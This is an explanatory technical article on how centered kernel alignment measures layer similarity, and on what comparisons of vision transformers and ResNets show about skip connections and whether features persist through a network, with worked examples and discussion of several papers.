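# How similar the layers of vision transformers and convolutional networks are to one another, and what this shows about whether features persist

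## What does it mean for two layers to be similar, and how does CKA measure it?

Representational similarity is the degree to which two layers, in the same network or different ones, respond to the same inputs in the same pattern. An image network has dozens of layers. The first receives pixel values, each later one receives the numbers computed by the layer before it, and the last gives a score for every class, such as "beagle" or "school bus". Researchers record the numbers in between, called activations, to see how much the layers near the output still resemble those near the input. They often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which turns two sets of activations into one score between 0 and 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing representations.

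The best-known use of CKA on image networks is a comparison of vision transformers and ResNets. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that the layers of a vision transformer are much more alike from bottom to top than those of a ResNet. They attributed much of this similarity to skip connections, which copy a layer's input past its computation. Whether the similarity means that what a vision transformer detects early on is still there at the end depends partly on what CKA measures.

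### Two ways to build an image network

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights over the picture and computes a weighted sum of the neighbourhood at every position. Each grid produces one channel, a map of where its pattern occurs in the picture. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a convolutional network that groups two or three convolutions into a block and adds the block's input to its output. An input x therefore becomes F(x) + x, where F is the branch and the path that carries x unchanged is the skip connection. The paper added skip connections because plain networks could get worse as they got deeper. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain network of 34 layers made more errors than one of 18 (28.54% against 27.94%), but with skip connections the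 deeper network made fewer (25.03% against 27.88%).

The shape of a ResNet's activations changes with depth. The blocks of ResNet-50, a common size with 50 layers, form four stages. Each block in the first stage outputs a grid of 56 × 56 positions with 256 channels. The later stages have 28 × 28 positions with 512 channels, 14 × 14 with 1,024, and 7 × 7 with 2,048. A block's output therefore has 802,816 activations per image in the first stage and 100,352 in the last. From one stage to the next, x and F(x) differ in size, so the network has to pad x or pass it through a linear projection before adding the two.

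The vision transformer (ViT) keeps one shape throughout. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches, 16 pixels on a side in the version that gave the paper its title, and mapped the pixels of each patch to a vector. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 such patch tokens. Each receives a learned vector that marks its position, and one further learned vector, the CLS token, joins them at the front; the classifier at the end uses only that one. From there on the network updates 197 vectors, block after block. A block has two sublayers. Attention lets every vector take in a weighted mix of information from all the others, and the MLP, a small two-layer network, then transforms each vector by itself. Both have their own skip connection:

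z′ = attention(norm(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(norm(z′)) + z′

Here z is the set of vectors that enter the block, z″ is the set that leave it, and "norm" rescales each vector before the sublayer works on it. ViT-Base has 12 blocks, and each vector has 768 numbers when it enters and leaves each block. Only the hidden layer of the MLP is wider, at 3,072.

### Representations, features, and why neurons do not pair up

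Here, a layer's representation is the whole pattern of activations it produces over a set of images. In their survey of similarity measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write it as a matrix with one row per image and one column per neuron, where a neuron is a single position in the layer's output. An output that is a grid with channels or a list of token vectors can be flattened into one long row. For 1,000 images, the output of one ViT-Base block then fills a matrix of 1,000 rows and 151,296 columns.

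A feature is a single property that the representation encodes, such as the presence of fur or of an edge at a certain angle. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations, which can involve any number of neurons. Papers on similarity measures often call the columns of the matrix "features" too, though, as Raghu and colleagues point out, a layer's features are spread over a large number of neurons. CKA computes one number from two whole representations, without treating any feature, in the sense of a property, separately.

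Comparing two layers neuron by neuron, the first with the first and so on, usually doesn't work. The layers may differ in width, as they do across the stages of a ResNet. Even when the widths match, the order of the neurons is usually arbitrary, because swapping two hidden neurons, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change what the network computes. One alternative is to search for the best pairing. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes two such attempts on pairs of separately trained networks. Li and colleagues (2015) looked for the pairing that maximises the sum of the correlations. Wang and colleagues (2018) used a looser criterion, looking for groups of neurons in the two networks whose activations are linear combinations of each other's, and found only very small groups in the intermediate layers.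 Pairing doesn't work if one layer encodes a property across a hundred neurons and another layer across a different hundred, because the individual neurons then have no counterparts.

Within a single ViT, the numbers in different layers' vectors do partly correspond, although CKA doesn't use this. Each sublayer ends by adding its branch's output to the vector on the skip connection, first number to first number, second to second, and so on, so the vectors after each addition share the same numbering.

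### From activations to a score

We can get around this problem by first comparing images within each layer, then comparing the layers. Suppose layer 3 produces nearly the same activations for two beagles and very different ones for a truck. If layer 9 does too, the two layers represent these three images similarly, even if their individual neurons respond differently. Neuroscientists were already using this approach to compare brain areas and even species. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review spanning neuroscience and machine learning, describes it as a bridge from two incompatible spaces to a compatible one, where an item's distances to a common set of items define its position.

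Kornblith and colleagues took an index from earlier work on kernel methods and applied it to layers. Let X hold the activations of one layer and Y those of the other, for the same n images in the same order. Computing linear CKA, the usual version, then takes four steps.

1. Centre the columns: subtract from each neuron its average over the n images. What remains is how each image departs from the average image, and a constant offset in the activations no longer matters.
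2. Form the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Entry (i, j) of K is the dot product of rows i and j. It is large when images i and j push the layer away from its average in the same direction, and negative when they push it in opposite directions. Both matrices have n rows and n columns however wide the layers are, and so the difference in width drops out here.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)². The result is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues devised in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent.
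4. Divide HSIC(K, L) by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L). Without this step the score would grow whenever the activations grew.

Geometrically, the result is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, if one reads each as a single long vector.

A second formula gives the same number:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The two versions agree because the sum of the entrywise products of XXᵀ and YYᵀ equals the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ, which equals ‖YᵀX‖². The entries of YᵀX are, up to a constant factor, the covariances between each neuron of one layer and each neuron of the other. Comparing all pairs of images is therefore equivalent to summing the squared covariances over all pairs of neurons, one from each layer. The score never falls below 0 because a sum of squares cannot be negative.

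Because the second formula relies on covariance, it detects only linear relations. If one layer holds a value that is positive as often as it is negative, and another holds its square, their covariance and CKA can both be zero even though the first value determines the second. Other kernels, which score the similarity of two images differently, can detect such relations. Kornblith and colleagues tried the RBF kernel, which is based on distances, got similar results in most of their experiments, and kept the linear version as their default. The full matrices take too much memory for large networks, so researchers estimate HSIC from small batches of images and correct for batch size.

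### What moves the score and what leaves it alone

Four images and two neurons are enough to see how the score behaves. Let the first layer place the images at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The averages are already zero. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √8, about 2.83. The second layer is a changed copy of the first:

| Change made in the second layer | Linear CKA |
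|---|---|
| Rotate the four points by any angle | 1 |
| Swap the two neurons | 1 |
| Double both coordinates | 1 |
| Stretch the first coordinate threefold | 0.78 |
| Drop the second coordinate | 0.71 |

Rotation doesn't change CKA because it preserves every dot product between images. If U is a rotation, (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the Gram matrix is unchanged. The same holds for reflections and reorderings of the neurons, which, like rotations, are orthogonal transformations. Uniform scaling changes the Gram matrix, but it multiplies the numerator and denominator of CKA by the same factor, so CKA stays the same.

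For the stretched copy, YᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal, so its squared norm is 40. YᵀY has 18 and 2, so its norm is about 18.1. The score is 40 / (2.83 × 18.1), or 0.78. For the copy with one coordinate left, YᵀX is (2, 0), with a squared norm of 4, and YᵀY is the single number 2. The score is 4 / (2.83 × 2), or 0.71.

In the last two rows of the table, stretching one coordinate gives a score of 0.78 and dropping one gives 0.71. Stretching loses no information, because a later layer could divide by three to recover the original. Dropping a coordinate puts the third and fourth images on the same point, and no later layer can separate them again. You can't tell from the scores alone which layer lost information. As the stretch grows, its score falls towards the same 0.71, because the long coordinate dominates the short one.

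If we delete the stretched layer's short coordinate, the CKA between the layer before and after the deletion is 0.99. The score stays high because linear CKA depends on variance. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite it as a sum over pairs of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, with each pair weighted in proportion to the variance the two components carry. A direction with little variance therefore has little effect on the score, whatever it encodes.

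### Why not an index that ignores stretching?

Before 2019, researchers often compared layers with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. It gives a perfect score to the stretched copy above, and to a copy under any other invertible linear map. One can reasonably ignore such maps because they need not change the network's output. If a matrix A distorts a layer's activations, the next layer's weights can absorb the inverse of A.

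Kornblith and colleagues prove a limit on similarity indices that ignore invertible linear maps. If two layers each have at least as many neurons as there are images, and their activation matrices have full rank (no image's row is a linear combination of the others), then some invertible matrix turns one representation into the other. Such an index must therefore give both layers the same score against any third layer. Layers in image networks are often this wide. When flattened, every block output of ResNet-50 and of ViT-Base has more than 100,000 activations per image, while the ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images. CCA is an index of this kind, so on that set it could not distinguish between these layers if their activation matrices had full rank.

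Their other reasons concern scale. Gradient descent is sensitive to stretching because it fits the directions with large variance first. Scale also appears to carry information. When they trained the same architecture twice from different random starting weights, the largest principal components of the two networks arranged the images similarly. Distances between images, which depend mostly on those large components, have also proved useful in tasks such as style transfer. CCA doesn't distinguish networks that match only in their large components from networks that match only in their small ones.

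This is a judgement about what ought to count as similar, and the paper calls measuring similarity between representations an ill-defined problem. It does propose a test, though. If one architecture is trained several times from different random seeds, each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. The first column of figures below comes from ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With nine or so layers, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. SVCCA and PWCCA are variants of CCA that discard the low-variance directions or give them less weight, and linear regression scores how well one layer's neurons predict the other's. The second column comes from an appendix, where Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using activations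 taken after each addition.

| Index | Correct layer found, convolutional networks | Correct layer found, translation transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel (bandwidth 0.4) | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% | 95.2% |

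CKA is best known for the results in the first column, where it won by a wide enough margin to deserve the attention. Normalisation matters a lot too. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the fourth step, found the right layer only 22.2% of the time. The second column, for transformers, gets less attention. Every index there did far better than chance, and linear CKA beat only regression, though it did better at other points in the sublayer, reaching up to 95.6%. A ViT is built much like those translation models, so the test supports linear CKA less strongly in ViTs than in ResNets. The argument from the theorem still applies to ViTs, because flattened images don't give CCA plenty of rows to work with, as the translation experiment did by making each row of the matrix one of 75,804 word tokens.

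The test also requires only that an index rank the right layer first, so an index can pass even if its absolute values have no particular meaning. But claims that one architecture is more uniform than another depend on those values.

### How to read a similarity heatmap

To compare all the layers of a network, researchers compute CKA for every pair and draw the scores as a grid of colours. Both axes list the layers from input to output, and the cell in row i and column j shows the CKA between layers i and j, as Nguyen (2021) explains in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, a blog post on a paper of the same name. The diagonal is always 1, because each layer there is compared with itself, and the grid is symmetric about it.

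A bright square on the diagonal marks a run of neighbouring layers with similar representations. If the colour fades steadily away from the diagonal, the representation changes a little from each layer to the next. The two off-diagonal corners compare the first layers with the last, so they matter most for judging how much of the early representation is left at the end. The stages of a ResNet are often visible. Kornblith and colleagues found that in a 62-layer ResNet, layers in the same stage resembled each other more than layers in different stages did.

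Most published heatmaps of these networks also show a fine grid or checkerboard. This pattern comes from where the researchers recorded the activations, so it isn't a discovery about vision. Suppose they record two sets per block, one inside the branch and one after the addition. The activations after the first addition are x + F₁(x). Each later block adds its branch output to this running sum, so every later recording made after an addition still contains x + F₁(x). These representations will resemble each other unless the branch outputs are large enough to outweigh or cancel that shared term. The recordings from inside the branches have no such common term, since each is an intermediate step of one block's calculation and no skip connection links it to the corresponding step in the next block. Bright and dark cells therefore alternate along every other row.

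Kornblith and colleagues showed this by plotting the two kinds of recording in the 62-layer ResNet separately. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) saw the same checkerboard in their ResNets and explained it the same way in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, the paper behind the blog post. They also warn that their plots have many more rows than the network's stated depth, because the depth counts only convolutions and the plots include every intermediate result.

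Transformers have more places to record activations. Raghu and colleagues recorded them from block outputs, normalisation steps and the hidden part of the MLP, and their ViT heatmaps have a clear grid. In the translation transformers, a checkerboard appeared even when all the recordings came from inside the branches, straight after the attention or MLP step. Attention outputs resembled one another, and so did MLP outputs.

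For the same network, a CKA plot that includes layers inside the residual branches will look darker and busier than a plot of block outputs alone, and an average over all its cells mixes quantities that behave quite differently. It is therefore safer to compare a ViT with a ResNet using only the cells where both layers' outputs are taken after a residual addition.

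## What did the comparison of vision transformers with ResNets find?

Raghu and colleagues at Google Research studied four ViTs and two ResNets. They first compared the layers within each network, then compared layers between the two architectures.

### Six networks and one protocol

In a ViT's name, the letter stands for the model's size (L for Large, H for Huge) and the number is the side length of its patches in pixels, so ViT-L/16 is the Large model with 16-pixel patches. ResNet152x2 has 152 layers and twice the usual number of channels.

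| Network | Blocks | Patches per image | Layers in the CKA heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 | 49 | over 70 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 196 | not plotted |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 | 196 | over 140 |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 256 | over 175 |
| ResNet50x1 | 16 | – | over 120 |
| ResNet152x2 | 50 | – | over 350 |

By default, the paper uses networks trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million images, but some experiments use networks trained only on ImageNet. For each architecture, the group chose one network that gains little from the larger collection (ViT-B/32 and ResNet50x1) and one that gains a lot (ViT-H/14 and ResNet152x2).

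For each CKA score, Raghu and colleagues drew 10,240 images in batches of 1,024, repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. Using batches as small as 128 or samples as small as 2,560 made no noticeable difference, and the choice between JFT-300M and ImageNet images mattered little. Sampling noise is therefore not a serious worry. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the paper has no error bars and the group had only one trained copy of some models. They instead pointed to agreement across several architectures.

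### A grid in one architecture, stages in the other

In the ViT heatmaps, lower and higher layers are highly similar, and a fine, regular grid covers the whole plot. Raghu and colleagues saw this pattern in ViT-B/32, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, which range from 12 to 32 blocks. The heatmaps of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are divided into separate stages. Layers within a stage resemble one another, but similarity scores between low and high layers are much lower.

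The paper supports "more uniform" only with these plots. It gives no average over the cells and no score for the first block against the last, so readers can see that the architectures differ but not by how much. An average would also have needed some care, because the ViT plots contain about six recordings per block and the ResNet-50 plot seven or eight, some of them from inside the branches.

Descriptions of the result vary in strength. Raghu and colleagues call ViT representations "more uniform" in their abstract and "highly uniform" later in the paper. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes them as "highly homogeneous across layers". One reason to prefer "more uniform", the weaker and relative wording, is that the result comes from comparing two architectures.

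### Matching ViT layers to ResNet layers

Raghu and colleagues also used CKA to compare every layer of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 with every layer of ResNet-50. The lower half of the ResNet, about 60 recorded layers, resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT. The upper half of the ResNet resembled roughly the next third of the ViT. The final third of the ViT did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet. These fractions are approximate and don't add up to one because the boundaries were read off a heatmap by eye.

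The proportions depend on which networks are compared. For ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50, Raghu and colleagues matched the lowest 60 ResNet layers to about 25 ViT layers, a third of the ViT. For the larger pair, ViT-H/14 and ResNet-152, the lowest 100 ResNet layers matched the lowest 30 ViT layers, about a sixth of the ViT. In both cases the ResNet took more layers to reach a similar representation. The training data also matter. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) repeated the comparison on smaller datasets and found a case where the ViT needed more layers than the ResNet.

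The cross-network result also limits how uniform the ViT can be. Its bottom quarter closely matches low ResNet layers and its top third does not, so its layers cannot all be nearly identical under CKA. Because CKA is the cosine of an angle, the scores for two pairs among three layers limit the score for the third pair. If a low ViT layer scores 0.8 with both a high ViT layer and a low ResNet layer, each score corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The high ViT layer and the ResNet layer can then be up to 74 degrees apart, which is a CKA of 0.28. If both scores were 0.95, the third could not fall below about 0.8.

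Raghu and colleagues write that the top third of the vision transformer's layers differ from the ResNet's "likely because" they mainly work on the CLS token, which has no counterpart in a ResNet. They support this with a separate measurement of skip connections, in which the CLS token changed most in the later blocks and the patch tokens in the earlier ones. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the flattened representation includes every token, the CLS token supplies only one of 197 vectors for ViT-L/16, and it could dominate the similarity score only if it varied far more between images than the patch tokens did.

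Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tested how much the CLS token matters before the last block. They ran a ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet validation set without a CLS token in the first 11 blocks, then inserted one before the twelfth. Its starting value was the same for every image, so it could only pick up information about an image in that last block. The network still classified 78.61% of the images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. They concluded that the token collects global information mostly in the last layer. The CLS token may well change in blocks 9 to 11 of the intact network too, so the experiment doesn't refute the explanation, but it does show that the network keeps most of its accuracy without those changes.

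### Which early attention heads resemble a ResNet?

A ResNet may need more layers because each convolution sees only a small neighbourhood, while attention can reach across the picture from the first block. Raghu and colleagues checked whether ViTs use this freedom. An attention sublayer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each compute their own weights for how much every patch takes in from every other. One can describe a head by its mean attention distance:

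distance of a head = average over patches i of Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · d(i, j)

Aᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j, and d(i, j) is the distance between them in the image. The head attends locally when the value is low and globally when it is high.

Averaging over 5,000 images, Raghu and colleagues found both local and global attention heads in the two lowest blocks of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, but only global heads in the two highest. They then computed the CKA between the early layers of a ResNet and the output of different subsets of first-block heads, ranging from the most local to the most global. The CKA score fell steadily as the subset's mean attention distance grew. This happened for both models against ResNet-50, and for ViT-L/16 against ResNet-152.

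These plots are among the few in the study with easily readable CKA values. Their scales run from 0.25 or 0.30 to 0.50 or 0.60, so even the most local heads matched the early ResNet layers only moderately. The group changed nothing in the network. They picked out parts of an existing representation and scored them, so the paper is generous in calling the experiment an interventional test. The result shows that the global heads compute something early ResNet layers do not, which fits the idea that early access to the whole image makes the two architectures differ. It doesn't show that this access is why the ResNet needs more layers.

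Whether a model develops local heads depends partly on its training data. When ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 were trained on ImageNet alone, their lowest blocks had no local heads, and both models performed much worse. The smaller ViT-B/32 developed local heads even when trained on ImageNet alone. Raghu and colleagues suggest that using local information in the early layers is important for good performance.

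Training techniques, as well as the amount of data, influence how locally a ViT attends. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained a small ViT with eight blocks on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in 100 classes. With only random crops and flips in training, the most local head had a mean attention distance of 0.316, where 1 is the diagonal of the picture. With a fuller set of techniques, the distance was 0.008. They traced the drop to CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. The distance was at most 0.024 in every training run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it.

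Santiago Toledo and Martínez's pictures have 8 × 8 patches, so neighbouring patches lie about 0.10 apart on this scale. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, as a small convolution might, would score about 0.11. A head that scores 0.008 can give at most 8% of its patch attention to other patches. It attends mostly to its own patch, so it is local but not much like a convolution. Santiago Toledo and Martínez show that the shortage of local heads in ImageNet-only models may be partly due to how the models were trained, as well as to the amount of training data. They don't claim that CutMix is equivalent to training on hundreds of millions of images.

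### Does a patch token still resemble its own patch?

Raghu and colleagues examined whether each patch token stays connected to its place in the picture when all the heads in the upper blocks attend globally. They first measured effective receptive fields, which map how strongly each input pixel influences the activations at one position. In a ResNet-50, the field started small and grew gradually. In ViT-B/32, it was larger from the start and became much more global about halfway up, but the token's own patch kept a strong influence throughout. For the attention sublayers, that influence was much weaker when measured before the residual addition. They concluded that the skip connections keep tokens tied to their patches.

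Raghu and colleagues used CKA to test localisation in ViT-B/32, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. They recorded the vector of one patch token in the final block for many images, then computed the CKA between those vectors and the raw pixels of one input patch in the same images. Repeating this for every input patch gave a map of how similar each patch was to the token. Tokens from the interior of the picture were most similar to their own patch. Tokens from the edge also resembled other patches along the edge.

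For a ResNet, a token was all the channels at one position of the final grid. These tokens were only weakly localised, with similar scores over a broad area. Tokens from earlier ResNet layers were better localised, but still less so than those of the ViTs.

Part of this difference comes from how the networks classify. A ResNet averages its final grid over all positions before classifying, a step called global average pooling. A standard ViT uses only the CLS token, so its patch tokens can remain specific to their own positions. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 with global average pooling instead of a CLS token, it localised significantly less well in its final block. This suggests that ViTs with a CLS token preserve location well, and that much of the contrast with ResNets comes from the choice between a CLS token and pooling.

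The test shows which patch a token resembles most, but a token can match its patch without retaining much about it. Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance, and in small pieces of photographs the direction that varies most is usually overall brightness. A token that carried little more than the brightness of its patch could therefore still match the right patch.

Ghiasi and colleagues disagree with this account of the final block. They took the classifier that a ViT-B/16 normally applies to its CLS token and applied it, without retraining, to single patch tokens after the last block. It classified 75.75% of images correctly on average, and 80.16% at the best position. If almost any patch token can replace the CLS token, the tokens must share much the same global information by then. Ghiasi and colleagues argue that the last block works like learned global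 pooling, which they say is in "stark contrast" to the strong localisation that Raghu and colleagues reported throughout the network.

Raghu and colleagues had run a similar experiment with the opposite result. They trained a linear classifier on individual tokens, using ten labelled images per ImageNet class. In the final block of the ViT-B/32 with a CLS token, single patch tokens gave accuracies of roughly 6 to 10%. In the version with global average pooling, single tokens gave 57 to 58%, and in ResNet-50 roughly 44 to 52%. The method can evidently find class information in single tokens, so the small number of training images does not fully explain the low accuracy in the first model. The two groups studied different trained models, with different patch sizes. The most likely explanation is that only some ViTs spread global information over all their tokens in the last block.

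The two studies agree about the blocks below the last one. Raghu and colleagues found clear localisation in the penultimate block as well. Ghiasi and colleagues found that single units in the hidden layer of the MLP respond to particular regions of a picture. For example, one unit in the fifth block was active on patches of gravel and inactive on the lizard lying across the gravel.

### From similar layers to "faithfully propagated" representations

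Raghu and colleagues introduce their work on skip connections by saying the uniformity of the ViT heatmaps suggests that lower representations are "faithfully propagated to higher layers". Their measurements up to that point had shown that distant layers arrange the same images in similar ways. Propagation would explain this, but a later block could also compute a similar arrangement itself. Low-variance directions could also change with little effect on the similarity score.

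Raghu and colleagues tested the idea further by comparing the size of what the skip connections carry with the size of what the branches add, and by training ViTs with the skip connections of one block removed. Those experiments address whether skip connections make the layers similar. Whether the propagation is faithful, meaning that little is lost on the way, is a separate question. The abstract also credits the connections with propagating "features", although the heatmaps compare whole representations. In their discussion, Raghu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that CKA summarises a comparison in a single number, and that more fine-grained methods may reveal further variation.

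In one experiment, they trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 on parts of JFT-300M and compared each block with the same block of a model trained on the whole collection. With 3% of the data, the lower blocks were already very similar to those of the fully trained model. The higher blocks needed much more data to match, especially in the larger network. This suggests that the higher blocks do more than pass on what the lower ones computed, since otherwise they should have matched with about as little data.

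Visualisations suggest the same. Ghiasi and colleagues generated images that strongly activate single units at different depths of a ViT-B/32. The images showed edges and textures for early blocks, then parts of objects and finally whole objects for later ones, much as in convolutional networks. This progression can still fit with the uniform representations across the ViT's layers, because the units belong to the hidden layer of the MLP, inside the residual branch. They can respond to something new in each block while the running sum on the skip connections changes slowly.

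## How do skip connections carry a representation through the network?

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Let h₀ be a token's vector after the patch embedding, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be the outputs of the branches in order. After k branches the token's vector is

hₖ = h₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₖ

ViT-Base has 12 blocks with two branches each, so the vector that leaves its last block is the sum of the input embedding and 24 branch outputs. Nothing else changes the sum along the way. Each branch computes its output from the sum so far, so later terms depend on earlier ones.

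### What a branch can do to the sum

Every earlier term stays in the formula, but later terms can cancel what it contributed to the vector. Suppose one direction in the stream encodes fur, and the stream has the value 2 along it for a picture of a beagle. A later branch can reinforce the feature by adding 1 along that direction, or erase it by adding −2. It can also leave fur alone and add something new along a direction the stream wasn't using.

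To remove fur from the representation of every picture, a branch has to read the value along the fur direction and add its negative. Attention and MLP sublayers both apply learned matrices to their input, so either could do this at least approximately. The identity path would still be intact, and h₀ would still be one of the terms in the sum, but later layers receive only the sum.

The Gram matrices that CKA compares split up in a similar way. Let S hold the centred vectors on the skip connection, with one row per image, and let F hold the centred branch outputs. Then

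(S + F)(S + F)ᵀ = SSᵀ + FFᵀ + SFᵀ + FSᵀ

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, use this identity, which holds for any sum, to separate two sources of information in a ViT's output. SSᵀ is the arrangement of images the skip connection carries, and FFᵀ is the arrangement the branch would give by itself. The other two terms depend on how the branch output relates to the stream. An image's own entry in them is positive if the branch reinforces the stream and negative if it cancels it. Both terms vanish if the branch writes only into directions the stream doesn't use.

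### Where a ResNet interrupts the path

A ResNet also has a running sum, but the sum is broken into pieces. In the original ResNet (v1), a block computes ReLU(x + F(x)), where F is the block's branch and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Because x has already been through a ReLU, it has no negative values, so a block whose branch outputs zero passes x on unchanged. The ReLU changes the sum only where the branch makes it negative, and the size of that negative value is lost. A later version, ResNet v2, moves the ReLU into the branch, so within a stage the sum changes only by addition.

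Both versions interrupt the identity path between stages. In ResNet-50, the skip connection at these points is a learned projection that reads every second row and column of the grid. It receives 200,704 of the first stage's 802,816 output activations and computes 401,408 new ones from them. Activations at the other positions can reach the second stage only through the residual branch. ResNet-50 has three such transitions, so no activation in the first stage has an identity path to the last. In ViT-Base, all 151,296 values have an identity path from the embedding to the final block.

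It is not always clear which ResNet version an experiment used. Raghu and colleagues label the ResNet in their cosine-similarity plot as v1. They give no version for the ResNet-50 in the companion plot of norm ratios, but it is presumably the same network. The ResNets in their CKA heatmaps include some changes from BiT, a family of ResNets that Google built for transfer learning, but the position of the ReLU is unclear from the description. The projections between stages are therefore a safer explanation than the ReLU for the stages visible in those heatmaps.

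### How large are the branch outputs?

Raghu and colleagues compared the two parts of each addition by length. Their norm ratio is

r = ‖z‖ / ‖f(z)‖

where z is the vector on the skip connection and f(z) is the output of the branch. At a ratio of 4, the network adds something a quarter as long as what it carries forward. They computed the ratio for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and for the ResNet-50, and found much higher ratios in the ViT at every depth.

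In the first half of the ViT, the CLS token had high ratios, so the skip connections supplied most of it, while the branches contributed a lot to the patch tokens. In the second half this was reversed. ViT-B/32 showed the same switch, and its MLP branches made most of the changes to the CLS token in the later blocks.

They also plotted cosine similarities, which ignore vector length. According to the caption, these compare the skip connection with the branch output, but they discuss them as if they compare the skip connection with the sum of the two. The second reading makes more sense, because a high cosine then means that the addition changed little. Read that way, the cosines show the same switch between the CLS token and the patch tokens.

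The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so its skip connection carries no information about the image in the first block, despite the high ratio there. Everything the token later encodes about the image has to come from a branch.

The switch also doesn't last to the end of every ViT. Lappe and Giese studied DINOv2, a family of ViTs that Meta trained without labels. They used norms to estimate how much the patches and the skip connection each contribute to the CLS token at the last attention layer. In the three smaller models, with 21 to 300 million parameters, both contributed substantially. In the "giant" model, with 1.1 billion, the skip connection dominated, and the CLS token was already close to its final state one layer earlier. They checked these estimates with CKA. In the larger models, an output computed from the patch contribution alone no longer showed the same pattern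 of similarities between images as the full output.

### What a norm ratio of three allows

A high norm ratio seems to imply that the addition preserves the old representation. We can test this on an idealised stream with 100 independent features, each with its own direction and a variance of 1 over a large set of images, so that a typical vector has length 10.

In the first case, the branch writes unrelated signal along the same 100 directions, with a total length 1/r of the stream's. Each old feature still has a covariance of 1 with its own direction and 0 with the others, so ‖YᵀX‖², divided by the squared number of images, is 100. The old layer contributes a norm of 10 to the denominator. In the new layer every direction has variance 1 + 1/r², which gives a norm of 10 × (1 + 1/r²). The score is

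CKA = 100 / (10 × 10 × (1 + 1/r²)) = r² / (1 + r²)

At r = 3 this is 0.9. If the branch instead spreads the same amount over 100 unused directions, the numerator stays at 100. The new layer then has 100 directions with variance 1 and 100 with variance 1/9, so its norm is the square root of 100 + 100/81, or 10.06, and CKA is 0.99.

If the branch erases 10 of the 100 features by writing their negatives, its output has a typical length of √10, so the norm ratio is 10/√10, or about 3.2. Ninety features remain, so CKA is 90 / (10 × √90), or about 0.95.

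| What the branch does | Norm ratio | Cosine, before and after | CKA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds unrelated signal to the 100 directions in use | 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Writes the same amount into 100 unused directions | 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Erases 10 of the 100 features | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A layer can therefore have a high norm ratio and still erase features. The cosine is the same in all three rows, so it doesn't distinguish them. CKA is higher for the layer that lost ten features than for the one where all 100 survive with some noise. If the branch overwrites the ten features with ten new ones along the same directions, the ratio falls to 2.2 and CKA to 0.90. A low ratio doesn't have to mean change either, since a branch that doubled every feature would have a ratio of 1 and leave CKA at 1.

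These figures are for one addition, and ViT-Base makes 24. If every branch added unrelated signal to the directions in use at a ratio of 3, CKA between the embedding and the last output would be 0.9 to the power of 24, or 0.08. If every branch could add its signal to unused directions instead, CKA would be about 0.33. Even at a ratio of 10, adding unrelated signal to the directions in use would lower it to 0.79. So a ratio of around 3 can't by itself explain a heatmap that shows high similarity between the earliest and latest layers. Either most ratios are well above 3, or the branches largely reinforce the existing arrangement of images.

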